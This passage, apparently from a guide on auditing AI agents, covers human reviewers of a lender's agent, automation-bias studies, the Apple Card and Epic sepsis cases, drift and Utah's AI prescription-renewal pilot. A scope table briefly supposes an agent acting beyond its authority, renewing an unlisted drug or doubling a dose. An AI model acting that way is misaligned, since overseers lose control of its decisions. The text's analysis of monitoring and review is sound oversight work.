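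If the allegation about the 1% target is true, an auditor should read the company's records differently, because staff who rarely departed from the prediction might have been protecting their jobs rather than agreeing with it.

Georgetown Law's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, a case summary updated on 8 April 2026, lists the suit in the federal district court in Minnesota. In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed, because the plan documents described coverage decisions as made by clinical staff and physicians.

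### Seventy-two seconds each

Suppose Ortiz approves 400 increases in an eight-hour shift. Ortiz had at most 72 seconds for each on average, or 63 with an hour of breaks. The average doesn't show how Ortiz divided the time. If Ortiz took no breaks and spent 10 seconds on each of 300 simple cases, the other 100 could have had more than four minutes each.

The time of a single approval is even less informative, because the $6,500 request may have waited in a queue for most of the eighteen minutes before Ortiz approved it. The lender should therefore also log when the reviewer opened the case. Suppose Ortiz opened it 30 seconds before approving it, and the file included a 1,200-word chat. The chat alone takes five minutes to read at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute, so Ortiz can't have read it all. A gap of five minutes wouldn't prove that Ortiz read the chat, since Ortiz could have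 been doing something else while the case was open.

An approval rate can only be interpreted with outside knowledge, such as how many requests should have been refused. If Ortiz approves all 400 requests in a shift, the agent may have made no mistakes that day. But if a later check of similar requests finds that 2% should have been refused, a reviewer who catches 80% of bad requests would approve 400 in a row in only about one in 600 shifts. That would be a good reason to investigate whether Ortiz really reviewed them.

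| Record | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval time stamps | An upper limit on average review time; approvals made in batches | How the reviewer used the time |
| Approval rate | A comparison with the known rate of bad requests, or with other reviewers who get similar cases | Which reviewer is right when two differ |
| Override rate | Someone had the power to refuse and used it | Whether the overrides were improvements |
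| Written reason for an override | A look and a judgement in that case, if the reason cites a detail found only in the file | How carefully the reviewer treated the cases they approved |
| Screen-access log | Which pages someone opened, and roughly for how long | Whether that person read or understood them |

### What access logs measure

Hospitals have the richest screen-access logs, and researchers have used them to measure doctors' time. Overhage and McCallie (2020), in *Physician Time Spent Using the Electronic Health Record During Outpatient Encounters*, analysed about 100 million visits to about 155,000 US doctors. The doctors spent an average of 16 minutes and 14 seconds per visit in the record system, about a third of it reviewing the chart. A clinic could collect a similar baseline for prescription renewals, which should take less time than a full visit, and look into any doctor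 whose times fall far below it.

These times are estimates, because the log contains clicks, keystrokes and opened pages, and software has to infer from the gaps whether the doctor was still working. A cutoff of a few seconds without input misses time spent reading a long note, while a cutoff of a full minute counts time spent talking to a nurse. *Using Electronic Health Record Audit Logs to Study Clinical Activity* (Rule, Chiang and Hribar, 2020) reviewed 85 studies based on such logs and found that only a minority had checked the accuracy of their measures.

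Even a perfect record of where a doctor looked wouldn't show what the doctor noticed. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty didn't report it, though eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

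### Reviewers given wrong advice

Researchers test whether reviewers exercise judgement by giving them AI advice that the researchers know is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues did this with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The scores cover all six cases, so if the whole loss came from the three with bad advice, it was about 28 points on those.

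Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong.

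Wrong AI advice has had smaller effects in studies with other designs. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to make estimates alone and then again with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned an initially correct estimate in 7% of cases. Committing to an answer first may have made the experts harder to sway, though the different task may also explain the smaller effect. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger, so slower reviews alone probably won't prevent over-reliance at a lender.

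Showing reviewers an AI system's reasons may not keep them from following its bad advice. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), with 457 US clinicians and written cases of acute breathing failure. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. Adding images that highlighted what the model had relied on didn't significantly reduce this loss, even when the images pointed to irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

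Evidence from lending is more limited but consistent with this. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which 1,400 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants for loans or jobs with the help of an AI recommendation. They followed a discriminatory system as often as one designed to be fair, and their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination.

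Participants in all these experiments knew they were in a study, and most received wrong advice far more often than they would in a real queue, so the percentages don't apply to Ortiz. But the experiments do show that qualified people who look at a case and have the power to disagree can still adopt an error they would probably have avoided alone.

### Fast approvals and planted cases

A quick approval can still be careful. An experienced employee may need only ten seconds to approve a $2,100 increase for a customer of twelve years who has never missed a payment. A two-minute minimum would mostly lead staff to leave the window open until the time had passed. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped create PxDx, made a related argument to ProPublica, saying that having doctors check each denial by hand would require hiring many more of them and add to the cost of medicine.

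If an exact rule can settle a case, the firm may not need a reviewer for it. In that case, it should record that the rule made the decision, and not put a doctor's signature on the result. For cases that do need judgement, a reviewer's speed still doesn't clearly show whether they considered the case, but the firm can test its reviewers more directly.

The lender can test its reviewers by planting cases with known errors in the ordinary queue and counting how many they catch. Airport security uses software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then notifies the screener that it was a test. The lender could plant a request in which the chat mentions a lost job, or one that relies on an income check from three years ago. If Ortiz catches 17 of 20 planted errors in a month, the estimated catch rate is 85%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from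 62% to 97%. The same test would suit a clinic or the physicians who review renewals in Utah.

The planted cases have to be rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, but only 12% when they read the same X-rays in a session where half the patients had cancer. A lender that tests its staff in a special session full of errors will therefore overestimate how many they catch in their normal work.

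The errors should also vary in difficulty, because a reviewer who spots a limit of $60,000 may overlook a remark about reduced hours. The lender also has to count wrongly refused requests, or someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Staff should know that the queue contains tests, but not which cases they are. The lender must make sure that a test case can't change a real account if a reviewer approves it, and a clinic must stop a planted renewal before it reaches a pharmacy.

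A catch rate describes how Ortiz usually works and can't establish what Ortiz did at 14:21 on 12 November. To get evidence about a single decision, the lender can hide the agent's proposal until the reviewer has read the file and entered their own limit. If Ortiz had entered $6,000 before seeing the agent's $6,500, the log would contain a judgement that the agent's figure couldn't have influenced. This takes longer than approving the agent's proposal, so the lender might require it only for the largest increases and a random sample of the rest.

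## Whether the decision was right

A reviewer who reads the whole file before seeing the agent's proposal can still set the wrong limit, because the file may lack the fact that matters most. The last of the auditor's five questions is about *correctness*, the agreement between a decision and the facts of the case or, where nobody can establish the facts, the best available judgement of them. *Compliance* is agreement between an action and the rules in force. A decision can have either without the other:

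| | At the lender | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Within scope and right | A customer meets every condition, gets $1,500 more credit and repays it easily | The agent renews a blood pressure tablet that still suits the patient |
| Within scope but wrong | A customer meets every condition, but her employer is about to close and she won't be able to repay | The patient reports no symptoms, but the tablet has begun to damage her kidneys |
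| Out of scope but right | The agent raises the limit of a customer who forgot one payment in June and can easily afford the credit | The agent renews a drug that isn't on the approved list, and the patient avoids a dangerous gap in treatment over a holiday weekend |
| Out of scope and wrong | The agent sets a limit of $12,000 for a customer who is already behind on other debts | The agent doubles a dose without asking a clinician, and the patient faints |

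An auditor with a good log can usually tell whether a decision belongs in the top or bottom half of this table, but she often needs evidence from outside the log to tell whether it was right.

No compliance check would flag the decisions about the customer whose employer is closing or the patient with damaged kidneys, because neither decision broke a rule. The clinic could add a condition, such as a normal kidney test in the past year, and a monitor could then catch the next renewal that fails it. The auditor should still report the helpful renewal over the holiday weekend as a breach, because the agent had no authority to make it and the next unlisted drug might need close supervision. If most breaches of a rule turn out well, the committee has a reason to relax it, provided that somebody has followed up all the breaches and not only those that turned out well.

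A sound decision can turn out badly. Suppose a lender correctly estimates that a customer has a 3% chance of defaulting, and she defaults after a car accident. Her default is very weak evidence against the decision. Among 1,000 such customers, the lender should expect about 30 defaults. Sixty would be too many to attribute to chance, but a recession could explain them as well as a bad model could. Outcomes are therefore better evidence about groups of decisions than about single ones. To assess a single decision, the auditor can ask an expert what the file supported at the time, without revealing the outcome.

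### What an auditor can test from the records

The arithmetic is the easiest part to check. For the customer who asked for a $5,800 limit, the auditor can recompute the affordability ratio from the stored figures and get 29.8% again. This would catch an agent that had divided monthly debts by yearly income, but it wouldn't show whether 3% of the limit is a realistic monthly repayment, because the lender chose that figure.

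She can also test consistency by looking for customers with the same relevant facts and different limits, or by replaying one case many times. Different answers to the same question suggest an error, since they can't both be the best one, but an agent that makes the same mistake every time will pass these tests.

Checking whether groups are treated equally requires more data. The auditor compares credit limits or refusal rates between groups, such as men and women, after allowing for lawful differences such as income. US lenders generally may not ask card applicants their sex or race, so analysts often infer these from names and addresses, which adds some error.

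### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple described a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, made the credit decisions, and its state regulator investigated whether the bank had discriminated against women.

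For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and obtained underwriting data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. The data covered the period from the card's launch in August 2019 to the first complaints. Investigators used *regression*, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor is associated with a result when the other factors stay the same. They found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the department found no violation of fair lending law.

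The bank could also explain its decision for each person who had complained to the department, citing factors such as credit score, debts, income and missed payments. The decisions appeared consistent with its credit policy. Many couples had assumed that shared finances entitled them to equal limits, but their credit records differed, and in some cases only one spouse was named on the mortgage.

The investigation is good evidence about equal treatment because it covered a very large group of applicants, whereas the tweets came from a few couples with striking stories. Without decision records, the bank couldn't have reconstructed its reasons. The investigators' criticisms were about customer service and transparency, including a rule, since dropped, that made customers wait six months before appealing.

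The investigation didn't test whether the credit limits were right. It compared applications and offers, not repayments, and the data covered only about three months of lending. A bank that gave every applicant twice the credit they could afford would pass the same test because it treated them equally. Within days of the complaints, the bank raised the two wives' limits to match their husbands', but that doesn't show the new limits were right, because nobody had shown that the husbands' limits were.

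Regression also assumes that the lawful inputs are correct, and they may not be. The department cited a 2013 federal study in which 5% of consumers had errors in their credit reports serious enough to raise their borrowing costs. The department also noted that payday lenders, who make small, expensive, short-term loans, don't typically report repaid loans, though unpaid ones often appear on credit reports. These loans can therefore damage a borrower's credit record but usually don't improve it.

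Suppose many women have thin credit histories because their mortgages are in their husbands' names. A regression would attribute their lower limits to the thin histories and find no difference by sex. To learn whether the model underrates these women, the bank would have to compare how reliably women and men with the same score repay. If the women repaid more reliably, their scores would be too low.

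### Why outcomes are often missing

A lender learns the default rate only among people it lends to. Suppose it approves 7,000 of 10,000 applicants and 4% of those default. Its records would be the same whether the 3,000 it refused would have defaulted at a rate of 30%, which would make the refusals sensible, or at 4%, which would mean it turned away 2,880 good customers.

Analysts can guess whether refused applicants would have repaid by looking at accepted applicants with similar data, a practice called *reject inference*. The guess fails if the lender refused people for a reason that isn't in the data. A more reliable method is to lend small amounts to a random sample of people the model would refuse. If the lender issues 200 credit cards with $500 limits, it risks at most $100,000 of principal and learns how many of these people repay, which it can't learn from any log.

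In the months after the Apple Card launch, Goldman Sachs similarly gave some applicants with little or no credit history a second evaluation, based on their purchases of Apple devices and the payment methods they had on file. Those who passed got a credit limit of at most $2,500. The bank ended the programme after concluding that the extra data didn't make its decisions more accurate. Because it chose these borrowers by their Apple records and not at random, it couldn't tell from their repayments how the other refused applicants would have repaid.

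Outcomes also take time to appear. A common definition of default is a payment 90 days overdue. A customer who got a higher limit on 12 November 2026 and missed the very next payment wouldn't meet that definition until February or March 2027, and many defaults come much later. By then the lender may be running a different model. The lender can watch for earlier signs, such as payments 30 days late, but some of those customers will catch up. It also needs to keep the identifier that links each decision to the account, or it can't match a default to the model version that approved the credit.

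### Alerts that remove their own evidence

In hospitals, acting on a useful prediction can change the outcome that would have confirmed it. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100, and the treatment prevents half of the deteriorations. Only 20 of the flagged patients get worse, so the model's apparent hit rate falls from 40% to 20%, although its predictions are just as good. If the treatment prevented nine in ten deteriorations, the apparent rate would be 4%.

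Suppose also that 18 of the 900 unflagged patients deteriorate. The effect on three common measures is:

| Measure | If nobody acted on the alerts | After treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Deteriorating patients whom the model had flagged | 40 of 58 (69%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| Unflagged patients who stay well | 882 of 900 (98%) | 882 of 900 (98%) |

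Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the observed hit rate differed from its true value by about 65%. They warn that a hospital might retrain or abandon a model because it is working.

The last row of the table doesn't change as long as the model affects care only through its alerts, so a hospital that wants one trustworthy figure after launch should count the unflagged patients who deteriorate.

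Ansari and colleagues propose recovering the true hit rate by estimating how many bad outcomes the model prevented. In the example, the alerts prevented 20 deteriorations among 100 flagged patients, so adding 20 percentage points to the observed 20% gives the original 40%. But the hospital can't observe how many deteriorations were prevented and has to estimate the number. If it wrongly believed that treatment prevents only a third of deteriorations rather than half, it would calculate a hit rate of 30%. Estimating the treatment's effect from ordinary records requires assuming that they contain every factor that influenced both who got treatment and who got worse, and nobody can test that assumption. The method also handles only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient, while many hospital models update their scores every few minutes.

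A hospital could instead withhold alerts for a random sample of patients, which would give a clean comparison. But once doctors rely on the alerts, those patients may be worse off. Tracking the overall death rate avoids this problem, but deaths can fall because winter has ended, or stay level because doctors ignore accurate alerts. The best time for a clean test is before launch, when a hospital can store the scores without showing them to anyone. The scores then can't affect treatment, though doctors' ordinary care will still prevent some of the predicted outcomes.

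Lenders can have the same problem. If an agent flags customers in difficulty and the lender offers them lower payments, some will avoid default, and their flags will look like false alarms.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical record software, released a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

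Researchers usually measure such models by the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

Outside researchers found a much lower AUC, 0.63. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reported that the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, and that Epic disputed the study.

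Part of the gap came from what each side counted as sepsis. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Later evidence favoured the outside researchers. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. Results varied widely between hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and at those where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

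The timing of the predictions raised a more basic problem. A model that reads the medical record can see that a doctor has ordered antibiotics, and patients on antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis. A score based on that order may be accurate and still tell the doctor nothing new. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, therefore tested the model on predictions made before treatment began. When the model used only data recorded before any tests or treatment, it did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

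#### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022 that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, with the old version running silently in the background. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It still performed well when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

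Most alerts were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. This is because sepsis is rare, and rarity also causes the false alarms in scope checks. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

The study also counted sepsis only in patients for whom doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated counted as not having it. Alerts might have prompted some of those orders, which would make the model look better than it was, the opposite of the error in the treatment example. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates hadn't changed after the switch, so a large effect of this kind is less likely. They also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the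 first hour without a blood count, because the model gives no reliable score that early. At one site this removed 30% of sepsis cases.

The result also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version on 198,494 hospital visits without showing the scores to clinicians. They compared the scores with three standard definitions. There were 5,832 cases of sepsis under one definition and only 2,366 under another. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition.

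A model's measured accuracy also depends on whether the evaluation counts patients or individual predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) evaluated a model that produces a new score every 15 minutes. The AUC was 0.86 when the test was whether the model ever flagged the right patient during a stay, but 0.62 for the same patients when the test was whether each score was right when it appeared. A nurse who has to answer the alerts will care more about the second method, under which the share of correct alerts fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one.

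Epic told Vaidya, a health technology reporter, that the pooled studies had mostly tested its first-generation models and that it already advises customers to validate models locally. The advice is sound, but it helps only if hospitals follow it. Epic said more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the outside validation.

### Drift in accuracy

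A model can also become less accurate after a good validation, without any change to its software, because patients, laboratory equipment and the way doctors practise change. This is called *drift*, and it is one reason the FDA requested comment on how AI devices perform in real use.

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) measured drift in a tool that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate the risk that each of more than five million veterans will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. Among the people the tool ranked in the top tenth for risk, the share who were hospitalized or died in that time fell from 18.3% in 2016–2017 to 14.3% in 2020–2021, which meant about 18,000 more false positives.

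A dashboard showing only overall accuracy would have missed the change. The published rates imply that the tool classified 89.9% of veterans correctly at both the start and the end. Overall accuracy was insensitive to the change because about 97% of veterans had neither outcome, so even a program that flagged nobody would have classified about 97% correctly.

The reason for the drift is less certain. The researchers found no significant drift before the pandemic. The share of veterans who had one of the outcomes fell from 3.8% to 3.0% by the end of the period, and a rarer outcome lowers the hit rate of almost any model. Some veterans may have been just as ill but stayed away from hospitals in 2020 and early 2021. If so, part of the apparent error came from using hospital admission as a measure of illness. Retraining the model without the inputs that had changed most didn't reduce the drift.

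Few hospitals have published results from monitoring AI in live use. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) screened 628 records and found 18 studies that met their criteria. Only a few of those studies monitored systems that were guiding care. They didn't systematically search regulators' or vendors' documents, so hospitals may be doing more monitoring than the journals show.

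Two of the reviewed studies give further reasons not to rely on a single figure. In one, clinically important changes in the data had little effect on overall performance. In the other, the model still ranked patients well, but its *calibration* had deteriorated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk have the outcome. If every customer's true risk doubled, a lender's model would still rank them in the right order and its AUC wouldn't change, but a lender that sets limits by estimated risk could lose money because the estimates would be too low.

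### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Because outcomes are slow to appear and often missing, firms look for signals they can measure immediately. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which researchers in two British hospital groups tried three such signals together. They ran two commercial AI tools on stored chest X-rays, 898 at one site and 564 at the other. Some of the researchers work for the company whose platform they tested.

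At the first site, the system flagged 78 images as unusual. Most had quality problems, such as a badly positioned patient. The system also tracked how often each tool reported each finding, adjusted for patients' age and sex. Most rates were stable, but it flagged three possible changes for one tool and one for the other. Each check had about a 5% chance of a false alarm and the researchers ran many checks, so some of these changes may have been due to chance.

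Luis and colleagues also measured how often human readers accepted the AI's output over ten sessions. Agreement was stable at the first site and rose at the second, from about 70% to 83% according to the fitted trend. The readers may have learned that the tools were usually right, or stopped checking. The researchers say their design can't distinguish these explanations because nobody had established what the X-rays really showed.

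The same limit applies to figures for how often an AI system agrees with doctors, including those from Utah's prescription pilot. Agreement is evidence that the system was right only to the extent that the doctors judged independently and were right themselves.

The study also lost part of its evidence because the platform kept raw monitoring data for just 30 days. The team extracted the second site's data after that, so it could report on image quality and AI findings for the first site only.

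Another method estimates the hit rate immediately from the model's own probabilities. If a model gives 1,000 flagged patients an average risk of 40%, the hospital can expect about 400 to deteriorate. But this works only while the model is well calibrated, and loss of calibration is one of the faults that monitoring should detect.

A hospital or lender can also run a second model and count disagreements. If the two models give different yes-or-no answers in 8% of cases, one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates must add up to at least 8%. The count doesn't set an upper limit on errors, because two models with similar training may give the same wrong answer in another 10% of cases.

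In *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, Okunola similarly warns that indirect signals may miss drift that matters to patients. These signals are most useful for deciding when and where to look. A sudden rise in unusual images is a good reason to have an expert check that week's cases, but a month without warnings doesn't show that the diagnoses were right.

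### How many clean cases are enough

An auditor can get a direct estimate of the error rate by having an expert review a random sample. Suppose the expert checks *n* decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an expert reviews a random sample of decisions and finds no errors, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3 divided by the number of cases reviewed. Showing that the rate is under 1% therefore takes 300 cases with no errors, or 25 hours of review at five minutes a case. Showing that it is under 0.1% takes 3,000 cases and 250 hours. If the expert finds one error in 300 cases, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

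A low rate can still mean many errors. If the agent makes 100,000 decisions a year, "under 1%" allows for nearly 1,000 wrong ones.

The calculation assumes random sampling. If the lender picks the cases, or the auditor reviews only those with complete files, the result can't be generalized to the rest. It also applies only to the period and model version the sample came from. Even if the sample contains no errors, there may be a problem in a small group. If 15 of the 300 patients are over 85, finding no errors among them shows only that the error rate for that age group is probably below 18%. A clinic worried about older patients should take a separate, larger sample of them.

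It also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, 300 clean cases support only an error rate under 1.25%, and if they catch half, under 2%. Planted errors can provide an estimate of the catch rate, as with Ortiz, and reviewers should give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Even an excellent reviewer can't detect a forged payslip that looks genuine, so a clean sample of credit decisions shows that the decisions fitted the file, but not that the customers will repay.

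### X-rays that no radiologist reads

Sampling matters most where no person sees the ordinary cases. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses letting AI report chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist. The idea appeals because the UK has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, but UK rules currently prohibit it because a human operator must sign off each report. Hospitals usually find reporting errors through audits that compare radiologists' readings, and those audits aren't possible if no radiologist has read the image. Staff also report few of the harms that medical devices cause, so relying on their reports would miss many errors.

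Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has called normal. Studies they cite report that tools set up for this task catch more than 99% of abnormal X-rays, but recognise only 28% to 67% of normal ones as normal. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 X-rays, of which 3,000 are abnormal, and the AI catches 99% of the abnormal ones and clears half of the normal ones. It would clear 3,530 X-rays, 30 of them abnormal, an error rate of 0.85%. Radiologists would then have to read about 118 cleared X-rays, on average, for each error they found.

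A random sample of 300 cleared X-rays would contain two or three of those errors on average, but there is about a 7% chance that it would contain none. The hospital could then truthfully report an error rate "under 1%", even though 30 patients had received a false all-clear. To support "under 0.1%", radiologists would have to review nearly all of the 3,530 cleared images and find no errors, and the AI would have saved them almost no work. The hospital could spread the sample over many months, but a fault that began in March might then go unnoticed until summer.

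The sampled reviews would also give radiologists normal X-rays to read. Those who see only abnormal ones may lose their sense of what a normal one looks like, and trainees need normal cases to learn from.

Radiologists would first have to agree on what "normal" means. Studies have used different definitions, and an X-ray that is unremarkable for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease would be worrying in a healthy 25-year-old. The reviewer also needs to know why the doctor requested the X-ray. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan, even if the AI is right that the image is normal.

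## A case examined: AI prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using an AI agent to renew prescriptions for patients in Utah. State law reserves that work for licensed practitioners, so Doctronic first signed an agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs trials of AI products that existing rules would block, and its Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses doctors. The division agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic for 12 months, as long as the company kept to the agreed terms. Federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

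The state published the agreement, so outsiders can compare the agent's approved scope with some of its results. They can rarely do this for a bank's agent.

### What the state approved

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the agent to renew a Utah resident's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The parties signed the agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025, though it is still headed "draft". The agent may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid. It may renew only drugs on an attached list, called a *formulary*.

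A patient first proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The agent reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a newer prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, a physician takes over. Otherwise the agent asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and how well the drug is working. It then approves the renewal or escalates the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

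The agreement has three phases of physician review:

1. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every decision before a prescription goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases every quarter.

The agreement lists measures for judging each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the agent, but sets no passing score.

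Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the number of requests the agent accepted and denied, the rates at which physicians agreed, user complaints, and redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases. It must also report any known harm from a renewal and submit a final report within 30 days of the agreement's end.

### Conflicting numbers in the press

Published accounts disagree on the number of drugs. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives 190, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives 191, and the commentary *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives 192. The signed formulary has 192 numbered entries. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state later removed butalbital and flecainide, which leaves 190.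 The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, mentions the removal of one drug, so 191 may have been right for a time.

Accounts also differ on how the first 250 cases are counted. The original agreement counted 250 patients across the whole pilot, but Fortune (2026) reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. The state has since amended the agreement to something close to Fortune's description. Each medication group now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions within the group and with the office's approval. If the groups are the formulary's nine drug classes, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group reaches phase two.

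Counting renewals by drug group gives the state more evidence about rarely used kinds of drug. But the blood thinner group includes both aspirin and apixaban, a much stronger drug, so 250 renewals that were mostly aspirin would be little evidence about apixaban.

Under the agreement, physicians check every case in the second phase, and sampling starts only in the third. Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic would check 10% of cases in the second phase, but the state's list of amendments doesn't include that change, so full review still applies.

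### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed in 91% of cases and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the rest. Either the first or a second physician agreed in 97% of cases. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

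Neither outlet gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the 91% came from 100 recommendations, the true rate could plausibly be between 84% and 95%, but with 1,000 the range would narrow to 89% to 93%. The state should have the count, because Doctronic's monthly reports must include it.

The percentages can still be combined. For every 1,000 requests, they imply roughly the following, counting only the first reviewer:

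| | Physician would renew | Physician wanted more information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Agent escalated | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

Physicians therefore agreed with the agent on about 85% of all requests. A program that recommended every renewal without asking any questions would have agreed with them on 74%. The agent had recommended renewal in 65 of the 258 cases where physicians wanted more information, or about one in four. That fraction is more relevant to the risk of unsafe renewals than the 91%.

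The 97% figure is high partly because of Doctronic's review process. A second physician looked at a recommended renewal only if the first had asked for more information, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. The second physician sided with the agent in about two-thirds of these cases. If second reviewers had checked every recommended renewal and were as strict overall as first reviewers, they would also have objected to about 6% of cases that the first reviewer had approved. Both physicians would then have agreed with the agent in only about 85% of recommended renewals.

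According to the state's slides, reviewers agree with the agent about as often as they agree with each other. This is good evidence that the agent's judgement resembles theirs. However, the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company needs good agreement rates to reach phase two. The reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney diagnosis, the agent and both physicians could agree on a renewal that would harm her.

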